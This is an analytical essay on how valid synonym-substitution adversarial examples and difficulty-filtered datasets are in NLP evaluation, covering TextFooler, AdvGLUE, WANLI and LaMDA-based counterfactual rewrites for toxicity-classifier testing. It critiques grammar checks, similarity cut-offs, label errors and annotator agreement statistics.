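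Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool instead of readers. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's, or 38% overall. Some of these were errors that people seldom make. In 3,115 altered texts, cases of "a" before a plural rose from 20 to 294, as in "a grates, lanky flick". A rule can easily catch that kind of error, but rules about articles and verb forms would miss the sappy motorbike example because it is grammatical.

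Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reached a much harsher estimate, concluding that 96% to 99% of the altered texts they analysed did not preserve the meaning. They had people judge individual word swaps and combined the results with a probabilistic analysis. Estimates based on single swaps can get that high because one bad swap is enough to change a text's meaning. If 70% of swaps were harmless and every text contained five, only 17% of texts would keep their meaning.

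### Cut-offs set from readers' ratings

Morris and colleagues then used ratings to choose new cut-offs for TextFooler:

1. They showed people pairs of words, without a sentence, and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves meaning. They grouped the pairs into narrow bands of cosine similarity, averaged the answers in each band and chose 0.9 as the minimum for a swap. TextFooler's own minimum was 0.5.
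2. With 0.9 fixed, they generated altered texts at five minimum levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per level. At 0.98, readers on average agreed that the texts kept their meaning, so they chose that level.
3. They added LanguageTool and rejected any swap that introduced an error it could detect.

The share of inputs for which the program found a test case fell from over 80% to under 20%:

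| Dataset | Meaning rating, old cut-offs | Meaning rating, new cut-offs | Inputs with a test case, old | Inputs with a test case, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

This procedure is useful because it ties an arbitrary-looking number, a cosine of 0.98, to a question that people can answer. But the cut-off is based on the average rating, so some texts that pass may still be invalid. If four-fifths of the texts were rated 4.5 and the rest 2, the average would be exactly 4, and a fifth of the test cases would still be invalid. Texts just above the cut-off are probably worse than average, since the ratings in the second step cover everything above each minimum. One cut-off also doesn't suit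 every dataset. Yelp's average rating stayed slightly below 4 even though it lost the largest share of its test cases.

The word ratings have a different weakness because the raters saw no context. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, point out that "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in one sense, but not in "I highly recommend it". They found that neither word similarity nor sentence similarity reliably excludes swaps that change the meaning.

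The new cut-offs also discard sound test cases, but it is hard to tell how many because Morris and colleagues do not report how many of the original test cases individually averaged 4 or more. They do print ten randomly chosen attempts on MR. The old settings produced nine test cases from these, and the new settings produced one. One of the eight lost cases changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and was rightly discarded. Another changed "riveting story" to "scintillating story" and "send it" to "dispatched it", which is clumsy but arguably means the same.

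The last example also seems to be mislabelled. In the original review, missteps send the story "down the path of the mundane", so most readers would call the review unfavourable. But its label must be "positive", because the program alters only texts that the classifier labels correctly, and the classifier labelled this one "positive". When the classifier changed to "negative" for the altered version, it was arguably correcting an error. Comparing the two texts could not have revealed the wrong label, however strict the cut-off.

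The word cut-off did most of the filtering. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two checks, the program again found test cases for 53% to 87% of inputs, depending on the dataset. Even a sentence-similarity minimum of 0.98 excluded little on its own, perhaps because the unchanged words dilute the effect of a swap. Removing LanguageTool raised the share of inputs with test cases by less than two percentage points. When the program could use only close synonyms, few swaps contained an error that LanguageTool recognised.

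Loose cut-offs had also distorted comparisons between programs. TextFooler's designers had reported that it succeeded more often than GeneticAttack, but TextFooler accepted substitutes that were less similar to the original words. With the same cut-offs for both, GeneticAttack's search method found slightly more test cases (12.0% against 10.6% on MR with the new cut-offs), though it needed far more queries to the classifier.

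A team that wants training data may care more that the new settings produce fewer texts. From 9,595 MR training texts, the old settings produced 7,382 altered texts and the new settings produced 825. Adding the larger set to the training data lowered the classifier's accuracy, while adding the smaller one raised it a little. Invalid texts may have caused the drop, but the sets also differed in size by a factor of about nine, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. Neither set made the classifier significantly harder to fool.

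### Whether the label survived

Morris and colleagues asked readers about meaning, whereas Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked their readers for the label. They used nine programs to alter reviews of at most 50 words from IMDB, Yelp and MR, and recruited 378 people, far more than the handful of raters in most papers that introduced such programs.

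The questionnaire had three parts. In the first, each person read five altered texts and five originals, one at a time and in mixed order, and answered questions about sentiment, grammar, clarity and whether a computer had altered the text. In the second, they tried to identify the changed words in four more altered texts. In the third, they saw those same four texts beside their originals and judged whether the edits had added grammar errors and whether they had preserved the meaning. With over 3,000 altered texts in the pool, each averaged about one reader. The study can therefore support conclusions about programs but not about individual texts.

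Readers gave the expected label to 71.9% of altered texts and 88.8% of originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues take the remaining 28.1% as the share of altered texts that people would put in a different class. This overestimates the damage done by editing, because readers also disagreed with the label of 11.2% of the originals. If readers disagreed with the correct label of altered texts at the same 11.2% rate, about 22% of the edits reversed the label.

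Reader confusion could also explain the 71.9% agreement. Readers rated the clarity of altered texts at 2.60 out of 4, compared with 3.44 for originals. Agreement would be the same if 44% of the altered texts were so garbled that readers guessed, and no edit reversed a label. Probably some altered texts were garbled and others had their labels reversed. Both kinds are bad test cases, but a fluency score is likely to help only with the garbled ones.

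The results for each program, ordered by how often readers thought the edit had added grammar errors, are as follows:

| Program | Expected label given | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Errors added | "Errors exist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 16.4% | 53.8% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 29.0% | 44.2% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 34.5% | 44.6% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 39.1% | 37.4% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 43.9% | 37.6% |
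| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 47.0% | 36.4% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 48.0% | 34.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 50.5% | 39.1% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 55.4% | 23.7% |

CLARE added the fewest grammar errors but tied with BAE for the worst label agreement, which was not much better than chance. Across the nine programs, added errors and label agreement had a correlation of 0.64, so programs that added more grammar errors tended to preserve labels better. Preserved meaning and label agreement had a correlation of 0.87. Nine programs are a small sample, but a tester who chose among them by grammar alone would have picked the two with the worst label agreement.

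CLARE and BAE take replacement words from a language model's predictions for a position in the sentence. These words usually fit the grammar but can change the meaning, as when "dull" replaces "brilliant". Chiang and Lee found that BERT's 30 most likely words included, on average, less than one synonym of the original word. Using a language model cannot fully explain why CLARE and BAE add fewer errors, since BERTAttack also uses one and adds the most.

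These percentages depend heavily on the texts. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested BAE on full IMDB reviews in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. Readers thought that 82% of the successful edits preserved the sentiment, compared with 55.4% in the table. BAE changed only about 4% of the words in the sentiment-preserving edits, while Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included texts with up to 40% changed. But Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of changed words and label agreement, so the length of the reviews may matter more. In one IMDB review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and readers still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment rating, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative.

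People were worse than programs at swapping words without changing a text's sentiment. Mozes and colleagues asked 43 crowd workers to change words until the classifier gave the wrong answer, while preserving meaning and grammar. Other readers judged that only 58% of the successful edits kept their sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for the programs. The workers could see the classifier's response to each change, which probably led them towards the same harmful swaps that a program finds.

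### Two counts of grammar errors

Dyrmishi and colleagues also ran LanguageTool, which found errors in 17.7% of altered texts. Readers thought the edit had added errors in 40.6% of them. The researchers conclude that a grammar checker cannot replace human judgement of grammar.

LanguageTool's figure is the share of altered texts that contain any error, including errors already in the original, while the readers' figure covers only new errors. If both applied the same standard to the same texts, the readers' figure could be no higher than LanguageTool's, because every text with an added error also contains an error. The difference in definition therefore makes the disagreement look smaller than it is.

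Some of the gap probably exists because the checker misses errors. Chiang and Lee found that the LanguageTool filter used by Morris and colleagues misses most wrong verb forms. Morris and colleagues report that 0% of texts had new grammar errors under their new cut-offs, but they kept only texts in which LanguageTool found no new errors. The readers may also have counted too many errors. They had just spent the second part of the questionnaire looking for altered words in the same texts, and the muddled rating criteria collected by Belz and colleagues suggest that people often treat an odd choice of word as bad grammar.

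The share of texts with errors also depends on length. Mozes and colleagues found an average of 10.8 LanguageTool errors per review in unaltered, full-length IMDB reviews, even after excluding capitalisation errors. Discarding every text with a flagged error would therefore remove nearly all such reviews. Comparing each altered text with its original, as Morris and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

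### Does bad grammar make a text look altered?

Readers suspected 60.3% of the altered texts of being computer-altered, and 21.4% of the originals. Morris and colleagues had found similar rates with single sentences from MR: readers identified 57% of the altered sentences and wrongly suspected 19% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers were more likely to report grammar errors in altered texts they took to be human-written (73.0%) than in those they suspected (44.6%). They conclude that perceived grammaticality and naturalness are not positively correlated.

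This result may come from reading the answers backwards. In the published table, readers suspected 44.6% of the altered texts when they answered "Yes" to the grammar question, 73.0% when they answered "No" and 63.6% when they answered "Not sure". The question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "Yes" should mean that the grammar was good. On that reading, people suspected texts with bad grammar more often than texts with good grammar, as one would expect.

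The "Errors exist" column in the table above supports the same conclusion. It comes from the same question as "Errors added", yet the two columns have a correlation of −0.91 across the nine programs. CLARE has the fewest added errors and the most existing ones, while BERTAttack has the most added errors and the fewest existing ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that the columns cannot be compared because they come from different texts and settings. That is a good reason not to compare their levels, but it does not explain why the order of the programs reverses, since the researchers assigned texts at random.

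Reversed coding would also explain why readers apparently found fewer errors in more heavily edited texts, while LanguageTool found more. If the 38.9% average in the "Errors exist" column is really the share of "Yes, the grammar is fine" answers, the other published percentages imply that readers found errors in about 44% of altered texts, close to the 40.6% with added errors, and were unsure about 17%.

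None of this proves that the coding is reversed. Dyrmishi (2024) repeats the claim and the table without correction in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Machine Learning Security*. Dyrmishi (2023) published the participants' answers as *ACL_2023_Human_Study_Adversarial_Text.7z*, and a recount of the grammar question would settle whether the coding is reversed. Until then, the study is poor evidence that grammar and naturalness are unrelated. The finding about CLARE is unaffected because it comes from the separate question about added errors.

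The results from Mozes and colleagues suggest that the two are related, at least when one compares averages. They measured grammar with LanguageTool and had readers rate naturalness from 1 to 5:

| Source of the edits | Texts with more errors than the original | Average loss of naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 92.4% | 0.89 |
| TextFooler | 56.5% | 0.68 |
| GeneticAttack (faster variant) | 37.1% | 0.32 |
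| Crowd workers | 34.7% | 0.27 |
| PSO | 22.4% | 0.17 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns. The naturalness figures cover only edits that kept their sentiment, and the pattern does not hold among those that also changed the classifier's answer, where BAE's texts lost 0.20 points and TextFooler's lost 0.67. The number of swaps may explain part of the link, since texts with more changed words were less natural. Grammar errors were still a poor guide to whether an edit kept its sentiment. TextFooler had the second-highest rate of added errors, but its successful edits kept their sentiment more often than any other method's.

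## Filters that pick hard examples for people to label

Reviewers' time is limited, and a text that every current model handles easily is of little use for testing or training, so some teams use models to pick out difficult texts and have people label only those. AdvGLUE, a test set, and WANLI, which is mainly training data, are two well-documented products of this approach. But a model can seem to fail on a text because the label is wrong, and its predictions can fluctuate because the text supports more than one label. A filter for hard texts therefore also selects texts with label problems, and reviewers see many more of these than they would in a random sample.

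### Why hard items often have bad labels

Suppose a filter keeps an item only if several models all give an answer that differs from the label. Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels in the whole pool, $f$ the share of items the filter keeps and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled items it keeps. The share of wrong labels among the kept items is then

$$\theta=\frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Filtering raises the share of wrong labels whenever $c$ is larger than $f$. It usually is, because a good model tends to give the true answer, which counts as a failure if the label is wrong.

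Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so researchers can check which original labels were wrong. By the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the test got wrong. In terms of the formula, a filter that keeps only those 1,892 images passes about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images and fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the images that passed were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model recognised, which is what someone building a hard test set wants.

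Guo also ranked the images by the classifiers' average confidence in the label, a common way to look for label errors, and took as many from the bottom of the ranking as the filter had selected. Of these, 58% had wrong labels and 77% were also in the filter's selection. A strict difficulty filter therefore works much like an error detector, except that the developer keeps the images it selects. Such methods work fairly well as error detectors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), experts found label problems in 41.4% of the ImageNet images that an automatic method had flagged and in 16.0% of those it had not.

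The evidence for text is less direct but supports the same conclusion. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered the inference datasets SNLI and MNLI. They trained simple classifiers on a model's embeddings of random parts of the data, removed the examples these classifiers got right, and repeated. When one of the strongest models supplied the embeddings, no model tested scored above 45% on the remaining MNLI examples, whereas most had scored 80 to 90% on the full set. But the stronger the model supplying the embeddings, the less the original five annotators had agreed on the remaining examples. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

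Other researchers have looked at individual cases. *MERGE* (2025) identified 30 SNLI and MNLI problems that every model in its tests got wrong, and human labels varied widely for 66% of them. In one problem, the first statement describes people signing copies of books, and the second calls the book their latest novel. Three of five annotators chose "entailment", presumably because people usually sign books they wrote, but nothing in the first statement shows that the book is their latest. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) examined 344 cases, drawn from datasets for checking claims against sources, in which a model had contradicted the human label. Only 68 were model errors, and the other 276 had a wrong label or were ambiguous. The researchers had already filtered the cases, partly by whether the model's reasoning was sound, which probably raised the share that were not model errors.

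### How AdvGLUE's texts were chosen

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built AdvGLUE from five tasks in GLUE, a popular collection of language tests. Two of them, the inference task MNLI and the question-pair task QQP, also appeared in the tests of AEON. SST-2 is about the sentiment of film reviews, RTE is another inference task, and in QNLI a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Most of the texts went through four steps:

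1. A program, such as TextFooler or BERTAttack, edits a text until one of three models changes its answer. The models are BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models.
2. The researchers keep the edited text only if it also misleads the other two models.
3. If the program changed individual words, they discard texts with more than 15% of the words changed. If it rewrote whole sentences, they keep the texts with the highest BERTScore.
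4. Five crowd workers label the text. It stays if at least four agree and their label is the original one.

Step 2, the difficulty filter, cannot distinguish a misled model from a correct one. If a program deletes "not" from an unfavourable review, all three models may correctly answer "positive", and the text will pass as an especially good test. The limit on changed words does little to prevent this, because it allows one word to be deleted from any sentence of seven or more words. It does block the deletion in "I do not like the movie", where one word of six is 17%.

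Wang and colleagues state that around 90% of the texts from existing programs either changed the meaning or misled human annotators too. This sounds like a human verdict, but it comes from a "filter rate":

$$\text{Filter rate}=1-\frac{\text{curated attack success rate}}{\text{attack success rate}}$$

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified originals for which the program managed to change a model's answer. The curated rate counts only the successes that survived all later steps. The filter rate therefore includes every text that failed step 2 or step 3, which nobody read. For programs that edit words, the appendix gives the losses at each step. These are the averages over five programs, as percentages of successful edits:

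| Task | Did not mislead the other models | Too many words changed | Workers disagreed | Workers agreed on another label | Kept | Rejected, of those people read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 53% |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 71% |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 58% |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 70% |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 68% |

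The automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of the texts, and people rejected a little over half to about 70% of the rest. Misleading BERT but not RoBERTa does not make a text invalid. If anything, RoBERTa's answer is weak evidence that the original label still holds. On average across the five tasks, people rejected 12% of all the texts and accepted 7%. The filters removed the other 81%, so the share of all texts that were invalid or ambiguous could be anywhere from 12% to 93%.

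The human verdicts still reflect badly on the programs. When at least four workers agreed on a label, it differed from the original in 27% of cases for SST-2 and 49% for QQP, with the other tasks in between. Most of these texts are probably false alarms of the kind Huang and colleagues found, although some of the original labels may have been wrong before any edit. Step 2 probably made false alarms more common, for the reason the formula shows, but nobody labelled the texts that failed step 2, so the size of the effect is unknown.

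### What five votes can repair

The four-vote rule is strict enough to reject some sound texts. On ordinary GLUE examples that no program had edited, the workers' majority vote matched the official label in 85% (MNLI) to 95% (SST-2) of cases, so the rule would have rejected at least 5% to 15% of them, assuming five votes on each. In the real review it rejected 53% to 71%, so most of those rejections must have been related to the edits or to the kind of text the filter selected.

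Some bad texts also pass. If a text is so muddled that workers guess between two labels, at least four of the five will still choose the original label about 19% of the time (6 of the 32 possible outcomes). One example that Wang and colleagues print from the finished set seems to have the wrong label. In the original pair, one question was about whether someone can learn MMA (mixed martial arts) at 26 and the other was about learning it at 24, so "not equivalent" was correct. A program changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?", so both questions are now about the same age. The label is still "not equivalent", but the models that answered "equivalent" were arguably right.

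The quality figures for the finished set are less reassuring than they look. Agreement among the workers, measured with a multi-rater kappa, rose from 0.11–0.38 before the review to 0.44–0.67 after it. But the researchers had just removed every text on which fewer than four of the five workers agreed, so agreement was certain to rise. They also report "human accuracy" of 85% to 92%, the rate at which one randomly chosen worker matched the majority. Since at least four of the five votes on each remaining text matched, this rate could hardly have been below 80%. Having a new group of workers label the remaining texts would have provided a real test.

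Wang and colleagues left more than a third of the test set (1,760 of 4,978 texts) out of this review. Some of these texts had distracting additions such as random web addresses, and others came from datasets that people had written or built from templates. They considered these texts valid by definition or because other people had already checked them.

Guo's audits of two image test sets suggest how much careful review can achieve after a difficulty filter. The developers of ImageNet-Hard removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, yet 32% of the remaining images from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. About half of the best model's errors were on those images. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear pictures of single objects after the model filter had run. One annotator found wrong labels in 10% of a sample, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The ImageNet-A filter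 was also less likely to collect errors because the model could choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so the low rate isn't all due to the reviewers.

### How WANLI's texts were chosen

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, wanted new inference examples that would be useful for training. They did not start from failures. They trained RoBERTa on MNLI for five epochs (passes through the training data) and saved a copy of the model after each one. They then looked for examples on which the copies gave different probabilities:

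1. From each label in MNLI, they took the quarter of examples for which the probability of the correct label varied most between the copies. This gave 98,176 starting examples.
2. They showed GPT-3 each starting example together with four similar ones that had the same label, and had it write five more with the same pattern. This produced 372,404 properly formatted examples.
3. They removed obvious failures and had 287,241 left. In most of the removed examples, the two statements were identical.
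4. They kept the half with the highest "estimated max variability", taking equal numbers for each intended label (the label of the examples GPT-3 was imitating). This left 143,619.
5. Two crowd workers reviewed each of 118,724 examples, and 107,885 of these became WANLI.

Variability as used in step 1 requires a correct label and a model that trained on the example. New text has neither, so Liu and colleagues used an estimate for step 4:

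$$\sigma_i=\max_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}\ \sigma\left(\{p_{\theta^{(e)}}(y\mid x_i)\}_{e\in E}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the new example, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of three labels, $E$ is the set of epochs, and $p_{\theta^{(e)}}(y\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the copy saved after epoch $e$ gives to label $y$. The $\sigma$ on the right is the standard deviation, which the formula computes for each label before taking the largest. If the five copies give "entailment" probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, and "neutral" gets the rest, the score is 0.28.

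The score measures change between epochs, which differs somewhat from uncertainty. If every copy gives "entailment" 0.5 and "neutral" 0.5, the standard deviation is zero and the example ranks at the bottom, even though the model is highly uncertain. An example that every copy confidently gets wrong also scores close to zero. The estimate also correlates only moderately with the original measure. On 3,928 MNLI examples held out of training, the correlation was 0.53, so the estimate accounted for about 28% of the variation in the original measure.

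AdvGLUE's filter compares each model's answer with the label and so collects wrong labels directly. The WANLI score ignores the label and should mainly collect examples whose correct label is debatable, to the extent that these are the ones on which a model keeps changing its answer. Liu and colleagues did not have workers label any of the low-scoring half, so nobody knows how much the filter increased disagreement. They also did not train a classifier on a random sample of GPT-3's output, which they considered too expensive, so the filter's benefit is unknown too.

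Whatever label problems WANLI has, it was useful training data. A RoBERTa model trained on WANLI did better than one trained on MNLI on all eight test sets from other sources, even though WANLI is about a quarter of the size. On HANS, which tests whether a model relies on shared words, accuracy rose from 78% to 89%, but on MNLI's own development set it fell from 90% to 80%.

### What happened to the intended labels

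Step 4 kept equal numbers of examples intended as entailment, neutral and contradiction. After the review, the labels were far from equal:

| Label | Examples in WANLI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 40,369 | 37% |
| Neutral | 51,374 | 48% |
| Contradiction | 16,142 | 15% |

Discards cannot explain this. If the reviewed examples were as balanced as the set they came from, about 39,600 of them were intended contradictions. The review removed 10,839 examples. Even if all of those were intended contradictions, about 28,700 remained, and at least 12,600 of them (44%) must have received another label. If the discards were spread evenly over the three labels, the minimum rises to about 19,800 (55%). The true counts could be higher, because some of the 16,142 examples labeled as contradictions may have been intended to have another label.

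Liu and colleagues' explanation is that contradictions were harder for GPT-3 to imitate, probably because it was trained on mostly coherent text. The filter may have made the problem worse. When GPT-3 wrote an obvious contradiction, the saved copies of RoBERTa probably all classified it correctly, so the example scored low and was dropped. An attempt that did not quite contradict the first statement was more likely to get varying answers and be kept. Labelling the low-scoring half would show whether this happened.

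Liu and colleagues were right to treat the generated examples as unlabelled from the start. If they had used the intended labels instead of asking people, at least 12% of WANLI's labels would be different. The dataset would also have been approximately balanced, which would have made it look better than the real one.

### Ambiguity or error

The WANLI workers could label an example as it stood, revise it first or discard it. The researchers dropped an example if either of its two workers discarded it. They kept a revision only if both workers had revised the example, because workers often simplified the text and brought back the patterns that make older datasets too easy. In the end, 3.54% of the examples had revised text. If both workers left the text alone but chose different labels, the researchers picked one of the two at random.

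For examples that both workers labelled without revising, Cohen's kappa was 0.60. If the workers used the three labels in about the same proportions as the final dataset, they disagreed on roughly 24% of these examples. That would mean about 25,000 labels in WANLI were chosen at random from the two workers' answers. Under AdvGLUE's rule, three more workers would have read each disputed example, and it could have stayed only if all three chose the same one of those two labels.

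The harm from this depends on why the workers disagreed. If one of the two was wrong each time, half of the random choices were also wrong, and about 12% of the dataset is mislabeled for this reason alone. If both answers were reasonable, none of these labels is wrong, but each is incomplete.

Liu and colleagues believe that most of the disagreements between workers were reasonable. In one example, the first statement is that violent crime "has dropped by almost half since 1991" and the second is that it has not dropped by half. One worker took "almost half" to mean less than half and chose "entailment", while the other took it to mean basically half and chose "contradiction". To see whether a third opinion would help, two of the researchers independently labelled 80 examples on which the workers had disagreed. They agreed with each other on only 49%, and in 12% of cases the two workers and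 two researchers together used all three labels.

This is fairly good evidence against carelessness, even though the sample is small. If the researchers would agree on nine in ten clear examples and half of the ambiguous ones, an agreement rate of 49% implies that none of the disputed examples were clear. At about 60%, the top of the margin of error, a quarter of them could be clear examples that a worker got wrong. The check did not include examples on which the workers agreed, where both may have made the same mistake.

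Real disagreement can also come from the task instead of the text. Researchers and linguists working on *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) found many cases that the usual definition of inference does not settle. For instance, "He is six feet tall" may or may not entail "He is tall", depending on what height counts as tall. They discarded such cases to focus on sentences with more than one reading, some of which they took from the WANLI test set. For those sentences, the dataset includes every label that applies and rewrites that make each reading explicit. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) similarly recommends checking inference examples for ambiguity before a person or model labels them.

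Choosing randomly between two reasonable labels is easier to defend in training data than in a test. Over many training examples, the choices average out, and a classifier can learn that both answers are plausible. In a test, each random label counts as the only right answer. If workers disagreed on the same 24% of the 5,000 WANLI test examples, a model that always gave a label that at least one worker chose would score only about 88%. RoBERTa trained on WANLI scored 75%, so at that rate about half or more of its apparent errors are on examples where the workers disagreed.

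Asking people for their reasons is a more careful way to separate errors from ambiguity. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes VariErr NLI, a dataset for which four annotators relabelled 500 MNLI examples and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. A label that nobody can defend on a second look is probably an error, while two labels with sound explanations suggest that the text is ambiguous. This method takes much more work than voting. The second round alone took 7,732 judgements, or about 15 per example. At that rate, the 25,000 or so disputed examples in WANLI would need nearly 390,000 judgements, whereas the entire original review took about 237,000 readings.

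## Rewritten comments for testing toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude or offensive. Because many abusive comments mention Muslims, Jews or gay people, a classifier may learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of abuse. Testers can look for this with counterfactuals, which are copies of a text with one property changed on purpose. If they remove the reference to Muslims from a harmless comment and the toxicity score drops, the reference was probably raising it. The edits in AdvGLUE were supposed to leave the whole meaning alone. Here part of the meaning has to go, while the rest of it and the correct label stay. (Other counterfactuals change the label deliberately.)

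A simple program can make such edits from a word list, deleting "Muslim" or replacing it with "Christian", but it misses indirect references that aren't on the list. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, had a language model rewrite the comments instead. In one comment it changed "headscarves" to "yarmulkes" and "Muslim woman" to "Jewish man", so the two edits were consistent.

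### From 16 rewrites to one

The comments came from CivilComments, a collection of about two million internet comments from 2015 to 2017. Fryer and colleagues chose comments of 10 to 45 words in which at least 80% of the original annotators had seen a reference to the group and at most 10% had seen toxicity. Each comment then went through five steps:

1. LaMDA, a dialogue model with 137 billion parameters, gets seven examples of unrelated rewriting tasks (making a sentence scarier, for instance), then the comment and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". It writes up to 16 rewrites.
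2. Simple rules remove obvious failures, such as exact copies of the comment and strings of punctuation.
3. A rewrite stays only if its BLEU and BERTScore against the original are both above 0.5 and it passes a 0.5 cut-off on a small classifier that predicts whether the text still refers to the group.
4. The program ranks the remaining rewrites by the average of BLEU and BERTScore and passes on only the top one. If nothing is left, it starts again, up to five times.
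5. People rate the top rewrite.

The researchers deliberately used unrelated examples in step 1. When they tried seven examples about transgender people, the last of which featured a weightlifter from New Zealand, the rewrites of 100 comments contained 31 references to weightlifters and 22 to New Zealand.

At least two people rated each rewrite, and a third settled disagreements. They judged whether the rewrite was fluent and consistent, whether it still referred to the group (openly or indirectly), whether it deserved the same toxicity label as the original, and how close it was to the original in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 4. A 4 meant that only the reference to the group had been removed, a 3 allowed a similar or neutral substitute, and a 2 allowed an extra change or a new topic. A rewrite passed if it was fluent, no longer referred to the group, kept the same toxicity label and scored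 at least 2 for meaning.

### Fluent rewrites that kept the reference

Fryer and colleagues first tested 200 comments on Islam, then 100 comments on each of four groups, reusing half of the Islam comments:

| Comments about | Rewrites rated | Fluent | Reference gone | Label kept | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam, first test | 191 | 95.7% | 71.1% | 96.3% | 62.3% |
| Islam, second test | 94 | 95.6% | 67.0% | 97.5% | 58.5% |
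| Judaism | 95 | 96.7% | 58.4% | 96.2% | 50.5% |
| Gay, lesbian and other non-straight people | 99 | 100.0% | 54.6% | 98.6% | 48.5% |
| Transgender people | 99 | 97.9% | 43.9% | 98.5% | 36.4% |

Fluency and label ratings hardly differ between groups, so a tester who checked only those would think the method worked about equally well for all groups. Most of the difference in pass rates comes from references that LaMDA failed to remove. Raters still found a reference to the group in 29% of the rewrites in the first Islam test and 56% of those about transgender people, even though all these rewrites had passed the classifier's cut-off. Indirect references may explain some of this, because raters counted a comment about a "bathroom bill" as a reference to transgender people even if it didn't name them.

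The high label figures are much less impressive than they look. Removing a group from a comment that almost nobody found toxic is unlikely to make it toxic. Simply deleting the listed keywords from the Islam comments kept the label 99.5% of the time, although only 46.6% of the results were fluent. The label figures also seem to leave out many rewrites. No whole number out of 99 gives 98.5%, and for the transgender comments the figure fits one failure among 65 to 68 rewrites. In the examples Fryer and colleagues print, rewrites that failed on fluency have no label rating, so the raters may have skipped the label question for some of the worst texts.

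For comments about Islam, plain word substitution did better than LaMDA, passing 84.5% of the time. Fryer and colleagues had matched each keyword by hand where they could ("mosque" with "church", "sharia" with "canon law"), which made it easy to replace several words in one comment consistently. The advantage disappeared for the other three groups, where substitution passed 35% to 50% of the time, though on only 20 comments per group. Changing "transgender athletes" to "cisgender athletes" still implies the original subject, because people rarely write "cisgender" unless transgender people are the topic.

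### Better rewrites further down the list

In the four-group test, 187 of the 387 top-ranked rewrites (48%) passed. One annotator then checked the discarded rewrites for the other 200 comments and found that LaMDA had produced a plausible one for 105 of them, but the ranking had put a worse one first. Counting these as successes brings the total to 292 of 387 (75%).

The ranking favors rewrites that are more similar to the original, so it favors those that keep part of the reference over those that remove all of it. The score from the classifier for remaining references could have counteracted this, but it is used only as a cut-off and doesn't affect how the rewrites that pass are ranked.

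Consider "How would you feel about opening a meeting with a Muslim prayer to Allah?", which Fryer and colleagues use in their instructions to raters. Besides counting shared word sequences, here of up to four words, BLEU marks down a rewrite that is shorter than the original. The first rewrite below is hypothetical, and the others come from the instructions:

| End of the rewritten question | Reference gone? | Meaning score in the instructions | BLEU |
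|---|---|---|---|
| "... a meeting with a prayer to Allah?" | No | – | 0.81 |
| "... a meeting with a Christian prayer to God?" | Yes | 3 | 0.69 |
| "... a meeting with a prayer?" | Yes | 4 | 0.66 |
| "... a meeting with a religious reading?" | Yes | 3 | 0.65 |
| "... a meeting?" | Yes | 2 | 0.46 |

BERTScore probably gives the first rewrite a higher score too, because "Allah" also appears in the original. If the classifier misses this leftover reference, the raters receive the one unusable rewrite and none of the usable ones.

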